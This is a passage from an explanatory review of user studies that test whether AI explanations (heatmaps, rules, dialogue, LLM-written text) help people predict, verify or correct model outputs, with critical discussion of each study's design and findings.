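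Participants went through three rounds. In each, they studied five images with the model's output, and everyone except the group without explanations also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at the five examples, which eased the memory problem in the earlier test. Colin and colleagues also left out the true answers.

With separate groups, there is no "before" score to subtract. Colin and colleagues divided instead:

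utility = accuracy of the group with explanations / accuracy of the group without

A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall figure combines the three rounds.

The first set of images showed huskies and wolves, and the model told them apart largely by the background, such as snow or grass. Without heatmaps, participants correctly predicted about 62% of outputs. With Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of the image, they predicted about 82%, a utility of 1.34. Two other methods also helped significantly. The second set showed leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape. Three methods helped, but the best raised accuracy only from about 75% to 85%. Grad-CAM was not among the three, possibly because its regions are too coarse to pick out veins and leaf edges.

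The third set consisted of red foxes and kit foxes, which the model often confused. None of the six methods helped. Utilities ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, and participants without heatmaps got about 60% right.

As in the earlier test, the model was right on half of the husky and wolf images and half of the fox images. Colin and colleagues did not balance the leaf images this way, because they didn't expect online workers to know any botany.

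The results come from 723 people who passed a strict screening. According to the appendix of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, participants had to predict a model's outputs in a practice session, answer questions about the instructions and spot repeated images. The screening removed careless participants, but probably also some people who struggle to read heatmaps, so heatmaps might help the general public less than they helped these participants.

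Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and a later review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), repeats the finding. The evidence is thin, because the control heatmaps had utilities of 0.95 for wolves and 0.94 for foxes, but 1.02 for leaves.

### Computed scores and human accuracy

Researchers usually rank heatmap methods with automated measures, so Colin and colleagues checked whether these rankings matched how much each method helped their participants. Their main measure of correctness, deletion, removes the most highlighted pixels first and records how fast the model's score for its answer falls. A quick fall suggests the heatmap highlighted what the model relied on. Methods that did well on this measure did not help people more, and if anything helped them less. Two other measures of correctness were no better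 at predicting how much a method helped.

Correctness may still matter to people. Baer and colleagues point out that heatmap methods also differ in appearance and complexity, so comparing methods cannot isolate the effect of correctness.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. They showed 166 people heatmaps from one of three methods and asked them to estimate how often a model classified a given kind of image correctly. Estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, compared with 20 and 21 for the other two methods. Yet one of those two, Guided Backpropagation, had the best values on four of the seven computed measures. Participants also completed the eight-item Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and scores did not differ significantly between the three groups. The ratings therefore didn't identify the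 method that led to the most accurate estimates, although its advantage was small. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether even Grad-CAM improved people's estimates.

The results for deletion were also more encouraging than in the 2022 test. For two of the three methods, people's estimates were more accurate for images whose heatmaps had better deletion scores. With other measures of correctness, better scores went with less accurate estimates, so it is hard to choose one measure as a substitute for testing people.

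Colin and colleagues offer another reason for the failure with the foxes. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influence the model's output, but not which features of those parts the model uses. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, a participant still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. In support, they calculated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps tended to help less when the regions were more alike. They suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity.

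Their own figures complicate this. Integrated Gradients significantly helped people with the leaves, even though its similarity score there was 0.411, slightly higher than any method's score on the foxes. *CRAFT* (2022) provides a further test because it introduces a method meant to supply the missing "what" by showing people patches of images that represent the visual concepts a model uses. In the same test, this method beat all the heatmap methods on the wolves and the leaves, but still no method did better than the baseline on the foxes. Either the patches did not convey the right details or the similarity of the regions is only part of the problem.

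### Explanations that people can question

In all of these tests, people got a fixed explanation and could not ask questions about it. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, tested whether asking helps. They recruited 200 people online for a version of the income task. One group received a report with all the explanations at once. The other chose from a list of prepared questions in a chat window, such as which facts mattered most or what would happen if one fact changed.

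Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people. They then learned about the model from ten more examples, each followed by a prediction for a slightly changed version. Finally, they predicted the model's outputs for the original ten people. The chat group did significantly better in this phase (p = 0.004). The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the model.

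The ratings may have fairly reflected how the groups were doing at the time, rather than being another case of people misjudging their understanding. Participants gave their ratings at the end of the learning phase, and the groups' scores during that phase did not differ significantly either.

Some of the design's controls are also weaker than those of its predecessors. Mindlin and colleagues scored the first phase against people's true incomes, not the model's outputs, so it measured knowledge of the task and can't serve as a "before" score. They balanced high and low incomes but not the model's right and wrong answers. Random assignment should even out such problems between the groups, but the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants. Among other exclusions, they removed people who justified a final prediction by "work-life balance", an invented fact that the model ignored. This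 excluded people partly because they had misunderstood the model, even though the experiment was supposed to measure their understanding.

Within the chat group, people who asked more about individual facts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51). The best performers particularly relied on asking what would happen if one fact changed, yet they rated those answers the least useful. The correlation doesn't prove that the questions helped, because more diligent people may both ask more questions and do better on tests.

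A freer conversation has not yet shown the same advantage. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people charts of how a model predicted bike rentals. Some could ask a language model about the charts in their own words, and the others had a fixed page of questions and answers. Neither group had this help during the final test. Participants answered about 48% of the questions on the model's behaviour correctly, against 20% for guessing, and scores did not differ between the groups. This was a pilot for a larger study, and participants made only modest use of either kind of help.

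## Timed tests of what makes an explanation hard to use

The prediction tests measure how often people are right, but not how much effort it takes them. A loan officer with a queue of applicants may have no use for an explanation that takes ten minutes to work through, even if she gets the right answer. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues timed people as they followed rule-based explanations, and varied the rules to find out which kinds of complexity slowed them down (*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, 2018). The same team, with one new member, extended the experiments to more tasks (Lage, Chen and colleagues, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, 2019).

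The rules stayed on the screen throughout, and the task was to work out the answer from them. Hase and Bansal, by contrast, hid explanations during their forward test because people might have copied the answer from them.

### Meals and medicines for aliens

Participants read that a machine learning system had learned what each of a group of aliens liked to eat in different circumstances, such as at the weekend or when laughing. In another version, the system chose medicines to suit the aliens' symptoms. The logic was identical in both, so the researchers could compare a setting where a mistake would lead to a bad meal with one where it might kill the patient.

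The questions were about aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each question concerned a different alien, so participants had no reason to assume that the previous alien's preferences still applied. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods were grains, dairy and so on. The names of the invented drugs began with the same letter as their class, so Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were all antibiotics.

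The researchers also made up the machine learning system. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble those an algorithm might learn, which let them change one property at a time.

### One alien, three questions

Here is a small rule set of the same kind:

> 1. humming or yawning = restless
> 2. restless and weekend → fruit or grains
> 3. restless and snowing → vegetables
> 4. laughing and weekend → dairy

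It is the weekend, and the alien is humming.

In the simulation task, the participant takes four steps to choose food that the alien will like. She finds "humming" in line 1 and concludes that the alien is restless. She then finds the line for a restless alien at the weekend, line 2, and reads off "fruit or grains". Finally, she picks a fruit or grain from the dictionary, such as rice.

In the verification task, the system has already suggested a meal, such as rice, and she has to decide whether it will satisfy the alien. The first three steps are the same. She then looks up rice, sees that it is a grain, and compares this with line 2, which gives the answer yes after five steps. Someone at a bank would do much the same to check that a refusal follows from the bank's stated rules.

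The counterfactual task keeps the suggested meal and asks whether the verdict would change if one observation changed. Suppose the observation changes from "weekend" to "snowing". The participant first takes the five steps above to establish that rice is right for the weekend. She then finds line 3, reads "vegetables", sees that rice isn't one, and concludes that the verdict has changed. These four steps bring the total to nine. Participants have to work out the first verdict themselves, whereas Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test gave people an output to start from.

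Narayanan and colleagues used only verification, and Lage and colleagues used all three tasks.

### What the researchers varied and measured

One experiment varied the number of lines in the rule set, from two to ten, and the number of food groups in each line's output, either two or five. Another varied the number of new concepts like "restless", from one to five, and whether the rules named them. Without the name, line 1 of the example disappears and line 2 becomes "(humming or yawning) and weekend → fruit or grains". The last varied how many times the observed terms appeared in the rules, up to five. Each experiment ran once with meals and once with medicines, and each participant took part in only one.

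The researchers measured response time from when the question appeared until the participant submitted an answer. They used only the times for correct answers, and subtracted each participant's average so that slow readers would not distort the comparison. They also recorded accuracy and asked for a rating after each answer. In 2018, participants rated the explanation from 1 to 10. In 2019, they rated how hard it was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), before they learned whether they had answered correctly.

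Both teams recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept only people who had answered a full set of practice questions correctly. That left 452 of 600 people in 2018 and 367 of 900 in 2019, when the researchers also dropped six people who had spent more than five minutes on one question. The 2019 results therefore apply only to the 41% of recruits who could already do the tasks reasonably well.

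### Which kinds of complexity cost most

The table gives the estimated change in response time in seconds, with statistically significant effects in bold. The 2019 figures combine the three tasks.

| Change to the rules | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | **+3.8** | **+3.3** | +1.0 | **+1.2** |
| One more term in each output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | **+2.4** |
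| One more new concept | **+8.4** | **+4.6** | **+5.9** | **+6.0** |
| Concepts left unnamed | **−15.3** | **−11.8** | **−7.9** | **−13.0** |
| One more repeat of observed terms | **+2.4** | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

The text of the 2019 paper reports the significant effects of length for meals, but its tables show them for medicines. The workshop version by Lage and colleagues, which covers only meals, agrees with the tables.

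New concepts added the most time per item, but one concept and one line are not equivalent amounts of complexity. Over the full range in 2019, four extra concepts added about 24 seconds and eight extra lines added 8 or 9. In 2018, the same four concepts added 18 to 34 seconds and the eight lines 26 to 30, so length mattered about as much. The ranking of concepts above length is therefore less settled than Lage and colleagues suggest. It also partly reflects the study design, because participants could skip lines that didn't apply, but the researchers had made every new concept necessary for the answer, so each one added a step.

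Repeated terms slowed people only slightly, by at most about ten seconds over the whole range in either year. Some people who build such models had trained them specifically to avoid overlap between rules, but Lage and colleagues suggest paying more attention to length and new concepts.

Both teams expected names for concepts to save time, but found that they slowed participants down. In the example, removing the name cuts simulation from four steps to three, because everything relevant is then on one line. Names might still help in longer use, since participants saw a new alien every time and had little chance to get used to the names.

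Response time also depended on the type of question. In the 2019 experiments, verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer. This order mostly matches the step counts above, although verification was the slowest task in one of the medicine experiments.

### Where the three measures disagreed

In the 2019 experiments, only the type of question had a significant effect on accuracy; no kind of complexity did. In five of the six experiments, the odds of a correct answer were between a fifth and a half as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions, even though the counterfactual questions were easier to guess. They had yes-or-no answers, while the simulation questions required choosing foods.

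Narayanan and colleagues give two likely reasons for the small effects on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so people could take longer instead of making more mistakes, and the practice questions had removed many people prone to errors. An experiment with looser screening gives some support to the second reason. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had people work through decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks by hand, and kept 930 of the 1,000 participants. They counted the operations each calculation required. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy fell for decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models.

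Ratings of difficulty followed response time more closely. Each new concept raised the 2019 rating by about 0.2 points and each line by 0.05. In their conference paper on the same experiments, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues suggest that ratings might be a cheaper substitute for more objective measures. But they caution that participants earned a flat $3, so anything that slowed them down cut their hourly pay, and they may have rated it as difficult for that reason.

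Verification took significantly longer than simulation in four of the six experiments, but participants did not rate it significantly harder in any of them. Looking up a suggested food and comparing it with a rule takes time but isn't difficult. Response time seems to reflect how many steps a task has more than how hard those steps are.

### Slow may mean confused or careful

The 2018 medicine experiments show why a long response time is hard to interpret. People became slower when explanations had more lines or more new concepts, but their accuracy fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new concepts. Response times alone would not have revealed this difference. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more carefully, while others just cause errors. In pilot studies, time limits made people guess as time ran out, and accuracy fell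 sharply.

Quick answers are no easier to interpret. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed how 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this last stage. One explanation contained a hidden instruction, which 87% of the people shown it missed. Yet final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds. People also spent about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice. In this experiment, a short time often meant that someone saw no need to read the explanation. The alien tasks ruled this out because nobody could answer them without the rules.

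Times are also hard to compare between people. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), the total time that 128 participants spent on the study had almost no correlation (−0.08) with how well they felt they understood the AI. Total time depends on reading speed and interruptions, which is why Lage and colleagues compared each person with their own average. An average time is also hard to interpret without another to compare it with. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to work out which move a decision tree would make in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and treats their average response time as a measure of how efficiently people can interpret the tree. The experiment included only one model, so it can't show whether another would have been quicker to follow.

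### Other ways to measure effort

Researchers can also ask people how hard they had to think. The usual questionnaire is the NASA-TLX, on which people rate mental demand, effort and similar burdens. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 20 healthcare papers that measured cognitive load (the mental effort a task requires), but only five used the NASA-TLX.

Such ratings can reveal when an explanation improves accuracy but takes more effort to use. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), counterfactual explanations improved accuracy in a cybersecurity task, but people took longer with them and gave them the highest workload ratings. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with increasingly detailed AI explanations, and some features raised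 their reported stress. Everyone saw the stages in the same order, however, so tiredness or practice could have affected the ratings. The clinicians also took longer over a diagnosis when the AI reported low confidence, which Rezaeian and colleagues interpret as caution.

Eye tracking doesn't depend on what people report. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), a study of labels on AI-assisted news, describes larger pupils as a sign of greater mental effort and longer fixations as a sign of difficulty with what someone is looking at. If an explanation is a set of rules, fixations could show which line slowed a reader down, but not whether she eventually understood it.

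### Following the rules and understanding the model

The alien experiments measure how usable an explanation is. The main objection to them is that a person can follow a set of rules perfectly and still know nothing about the model the rules are supposed to explain, for instance because the rules describe the model incorrectly.

The objection is weaker when the rules are the model itself, as Lage and colleagues present them in the conference paper, because anyone who can follow the rules can work out the output for any input. Slack and colleagues defend these tasks, although they are artificial, and treat success at them as a minimum requirement. They argue that a model people cannot follow even when they can see its workings should not count as interpretable. They add that the skill has practical uses, since a defence lawyer might need to check that a client's risk score was calculated correctly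 and argue about how much a small change in the facts would alter it.

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested how much people retain after the rules explaining a model are taken away. In the study, 340 people predicted a neural network's classifications of wines or mushrooms, with feedback after each answer. One group had rules that matched the network on 90% of the items. With the rules in view, this group predicted 79% of the mushroom outputs and 75% of the wine outputs correctly. Without the rules, they got 64% right on both. Guessing would get 50%, so they had learned something, but much of their earlier success had come from reading the rules.

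Another group saw weights, numbers by which to multiply each fact, and did about equally well with and without them. Rawshan and colleagues take this as a sign that weights are easier to internalise. On the mushroom task, though, people who could see the weights got only 66% right, so their accuracy could not fall much further when the weights were removed.

Participants also had to change one fact so that the network's output would flip. On the wines, they succeeded 27% of the time with rules and 44% with weights. To explain such results, Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated user that picks whichever strategy offers the best trade-off between accuracy and effort:

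value = chance of success − γ × expected time

Here γ is how much the user minds spending time. The simulated user takes one second to read an item and two to do a sum. These times are based on earlier research, not on the participants' own response times. The simulation suggests that people given rules repeated a change they had made before in about 43% of trials. This strategy was quick and didn't require them to look at the rules, but it was the least successful.

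## Whether test results carry over to decisions and to spotting errors

The most serious objection to proxy tasks, such as predicting outputs or working through rules, is that people might do well on them with an explanation and still make poor decisions with it. A loan officer, for example, has to decide who gets a loan, and predicting the bank's model is useful to her only if it improves those decisions. The model helps her only if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

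### Two tasks with the same plates of food

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a proxy task and a decision task from the same 24 photographs of food. The question about each plate was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time.

In the proxy task, 183 online workers saw the plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 workers answered the question about fat themselves, without seeing the true figure. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

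Everyone who got explanations saw "inductive" ones for half of the plates and "deductive" ones for the rest. Inductive explanations showed photographs of four plates that the AI treated as similar, while deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either style could expose a mistake. The AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a careful reader could spot the error from the four similar plates. Another time, it listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

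| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share who preferred this style | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: share who preferred this style | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
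| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the similar plates in the proxy task and the ingredient lists in the decision task. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they did much better with the similar plates. They rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations about equally with both styles, so the ratings did not reflect the 15-point difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

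Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by mental effort. Participants had to study the explanations to do the proxy task properly, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding, so they favoured the easier style. In the decision task, they could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did so with the lists, and may also have seen the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI. This remains a guess, because the experiments did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations.

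The paper concludes that results on proxy tasks did not predict results on the decision task. This is true of trust and preference, but the case against prediction scores is weaker. The two styles tied on prediction, so the scores did not show a real difference, but they did not favour the wrong style either. A designer who chose by preference in the proxy task would have picked the similar plates, with which people later caught more errors. Choosing by preference in the more realistic task would have led to the worse choice. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against relying on ratings than against using proxy tasks.

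The prediction test also lacked Hase and Bansal's control for people who just give the true answer. The true fat content was on the screen, so anyone answering that way would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 64%, and this score is hard to interpret as a measure of their understanding.

Explanations did help with decisions overall. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with recommendations and 74% with explanations as well, though this only brought them level with the AI. Which style is better depends on how often the AI errs. The lists had a 3-point advantage when the AI was right, which was not statistically significant, and a 15-point disadvantage when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the two styles break even when

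3p = 15(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.83

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the lists would be about two points ahead, assuming people behaved the same way and the 3-point advantage is real. They would still be the worse choice where missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a good recommendation.

### Thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, nine trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand. These answers match the results of the proxy task, although the participants were making real decisions about the plates. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that having to talk about the explanations made people study them, as the proxy task had. If so, asking people to think aloud can change the behaviour being studied.

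Eleven participants are too few to settle this. If participants had no preference on average, eight or more of the eleven would still choose the similar plates about one time in nine. Graduate students may also differ from online workers in how they read explanations. The participants went along with wrong recommendations more often when they saw similar plates, the opposite of the online result, even though extra attention should have helped them catch mistakes. Some did not notice that the main dish differed from the four examples.

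### Apartments with too many bathrooms

The food experiments used different people for prediction and for decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had the same people do both. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway, and nearly all had a model to help them. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden. The two-fact model was simple enough to do in one's head:

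price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and saw the true price of each. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between their guess and the model's prediction measured how well they could simulate the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the prediction measured how closely they followed it. Ten of the new apartments were ordinary, and for these both models gave the same price after rounding, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

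The last two apartments had odd layouts, and the model priced them far too high. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. Anyone who noticed the layout had good reason to estimate a price well below the model's.

The table shows how people with visible workings compared with the others. A dash means that the experiment did not include the comparison.

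| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model (two visible facts against all other versions) | Better (p < .001) | Better (p < .001) | – | – |
| Following it on ordinary apartments (two visible facts against eight hidden) | No clear difference (p = .50) | No clear difference (p = .63) | No clear difference (p = .38) | – |
| Correcting the three-bathroom price (visible against hidden) | Worse (p = .003) | Worse (p < .001) | No clear difference (p = .85) | Worse without a warning (p < .001); no clear difference with one (p > .99) |

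As in the rule-following experiments, people found a short, visible model easiest to predict. But they did not follow it more closely, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying its prices than by adjusting them. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-fact model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than those with the hidden eight-fact model (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but their own estimates were no closer to the model's.

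The third experiment used another measure of reliance, which takes account of what people thought before they saw the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after the model predicts $1.4 million has a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the prediction. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible model that used two facts and the hidden model that used eight. It also didn't matter whether the researchers said the predictions came from a model or a human expert.

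For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its bad price than people who used the model with its workings hidden. The difference was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and just over a third in the second and fourth. The other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so the researchers could compare estimates with its sale price. In the first two experiments, people without any model came closest to that price on average, and people who could see the model's workings did worse than those who used it with the workings hidden.

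### Knowing the formula and missing the mistake

A participant can predict the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment from the formula alone. Recognizing that the price is wrong requires knowing that a third bathroom adds little value to a small one-bedroom apartment, which isn't in the formula. Speith and colleagues call the first ability predicting and the second assessing. This distinction explains why the best predictors were no better at catching the error, but not why people who could see the model's workings were sometimes worse at it.

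Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay near a number people have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses of the model's output stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. Someone who knew the formula would have guessed about $1.5 million, so they had a very high number in view. People who couldn't see the model's workings often guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. The other suggested cause is information overload. People busy with the model's numbers may not notice that an apartment is odd.

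In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and their own first estimate stayed on the screen. Seeing the model's workings no longer put people at a disadvantage, as expected under either cause. In the fourth experiment, people did not guess the model's output, which removed that source of anchoring, and the disadvantage came back. Half of the participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the warning corrected the price more, and seeing the model's workings no longer made a clear difference.

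This supports the overload account but doesn't prove it. The warning drew attention directly to the fault, so it would also have helped people who had noticed the layout but trusted a formula they could follow. Two numbers and a subtraction are also not much information to process. The eight-fact model with visible workings provides stronger evidence. In the first two experiments, the people who saw it were the worst at predicting the model's output, and their own price estimates were the least accurate of any group with a model.

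The experiments also gave people little reason to look for mistakes. Participants earned a flat fee, and both odd apartments came at the end, after ten on which the model had worked normally. The researchers found the model's weakness by looking at its formula, where they noticed the large value given to a bathroom, and they designed the odd apartments to expose it. Seeing how a model works can evidently help someone who is looking for errors, even if it doesn't help people who are estimating prices.

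### A system that could not see colour

People may also need to recognise that a system lacks a whole ability, not just that it has made a single mistake such as overpricing an apartment. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing an ability from AI systems trained to answer questions about images and explain their answers in a sentence. For half of the items, the systems received the image in greyscale, while the 160 participants always saw it in colour and did not know about the change. The researchers kept only items that a system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale, so they could attribute each wrong answer to the missing colour.

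Half of the participants saw only the answers, and half also saw explanations. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. Unlike most ratings, these can be checked, because the researchers knew which ability was missing. The table gives the average ratings for the greyscale items.

| What people rated | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
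|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| General scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Sieker and colleagues had expected explanations to lower the rating for colour, or at least not to raise it, but every rating rose. They conclude that explanations create an illusion of competence, which seems right for colour. However, the higher ratings for shapes and materials may have been more accurate, since the systems still had the information they needed to recognise both. People who saw explanations also rated colour slightly further below shapes and materials than people who didn't, so the explanations may have helped them a little to locate the fault.

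The explanations themselves caused much of the trouble. One system received a greyscale photo of a summer scene, answered that the season was autumn, and explained that "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had presumably guessed the green from the context. A participant looking at green trees had no reason to suspect that the system lacked colour information. The result therefore reflects the poor correctness of the explanations at least as much as the people who read them.

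Participants also had little chance to learn how the faulty system behaved. Each rated 32 items, a mix of colour and greyscale from different systems, all presented as the work of an AI system. Sieker and colleagues mixed the items to stop people from getting used to one pattern, but noticing a pattern is how someone would normally discover that a system can't detect colour.

### Explanations written by language models

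Language models now write longer, more fluent explanations than these one-sentence reasons. Fluency could help people check an answer or persuade them to accept a wrong one. In three experiments, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the task. Their work first became known as the "Persuasion Paradox" study, but the November 2026 version reports mixed results and has a new title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

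In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles that required completing a pattern of shapes. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation. The explanation was either text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, or a heatmap from a network trained on such puzzles. When a student had disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, the student was correct 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy went from 65% to 62%. The explanations made no significant difference in either case, although an experiment with so few students could have missed one.

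In the other two experiments, separate groups received different kinds of help and answered ten questions each. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Among 100 students solving visual puzzles, those who saw the AI's answer did better than those who didn't, but adding text, heatmaps or the AI's stated probabilities did not significantly improve performance further. Among 80 students answering logic questions from the US law school admission test, those given the language model's explanations were the most accurate, ahead even of those given explanations by human experts. Students also rated the model's explanations highest, so ratings matched performance in this experiment.

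One likely reason is that a reader can check an argument about a logic question line by line, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less useful on the logic questions, because the model often gave high probabilities to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues caution that the task, the model and the explanations all changed at once, so they can't say which change made the difference.

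Other experiments found more harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the incorrect ones. Adding a language model's explanations made people follow both more often, and the increase was at least as large for incorrect predictions. Average accuracy did not improve. An earlier study of text classification and question answering, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), also found that explanations increased blind trust. For *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, but lowered it when the AI was wrong.

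### What a failed test can rule out

A bad score on a proxy task is still a good reason to reject an explanation before taking up doctors' or loan officers' time, although a good score doesn't prove that the explanation is useful. If people study an explanation with nothing else to do and can't work out how the model will behave, a busy loan officer will probably learn even less from it. Buçinca and colleagues' account of their own results supports this, since they argue that proxy tasks make people pay more attention to explanations than they would when making decisions.

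The defence works only if the decision requires the ability that the test measures. In the apartment experiments, people who could not see the model's workings were worse at predicting its prices than people who saw the workings of the two-fact version, but they were sometimes better at correcting its worst price. A designer who rejected the hidden versions for poor prediction scores would have discarded the ones that sometimes led to fewer missed errors. The failure also has to be clear, and Hase and Bansal's intervals were so wide that most of their explanations neither passed nor failed. The language model's explanations did little for visual puzzles but helped with logic questions, so a failure on one task may not apply to another.

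Researchers can test whether explanations help people catch errors by including cases where the model is wrong and scoring them separately. An average over all cases can hide opposite effects when the model is right and when it is wrong. It is hard to include enough errors while keeping the test realistic. Participants in the food experiment saw only three mistakes with each style of explanation, and those in the first three apartment experiments saw two large ones. Cohen and colleagues used an AI that was wrong on four questions in ten, an error rate few people would tolerate in practice, and frequent errors may make participants unusually wary.

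People can also catch an error without understanding it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues counted a mistake as corrected if someone moved away from the model's price towards a better one, whatever the reason. A participant could reject $1.5 million for a one-bedroom apartment because it sounded absurd, without realising that the number of bathrooms had caused the error.

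## Interviewing and observing data scientists at work

Researchers can learn more about why people accept or reject a model's output by watching them work and asking them about it. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed data scientists, who build models and are supposed to catch their faults. On average, those they observed missed more than half of the problems built into the task, yet felt confident that they understood the charts.

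### Six interviews, eleven sessions and a survey

The team first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about what goes wrong when they build and check models. From the interviews, the team identified six common problems, such as badly filled-in missing values. The researchers learned which problems were realistic, but not whether explanation tools help people find them.

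The researchers then ran a contextual inquiry, in which they watched people do something close to their normal work. Eleven data scientists each received a code notebook containing 1994 US census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for explaining the model. They explored these freely, then answered ten questions. For each question, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they understood the charts and that the explanations were reasonable. The sessions could show how people used the charts and what reasons they gave, but not how common those reasons are.

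A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience addressed that gap. Each respondent saw charts from one of the two tools, chosen at random. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names so that the least important facts appeared most important. Respondents couldn't run their own code, and the researchers couldn't ask them follow-up questions.

One tool displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input. Each contribution can be drawn as a curve, so the charts show the model itself. The other tool was SHAP, applied to a model made of many small decision trees. Survey respondents read the GAM charts more accurately, but the two tools explained different models, so the difference may not be due to the tools alone.

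### A spike at age 38

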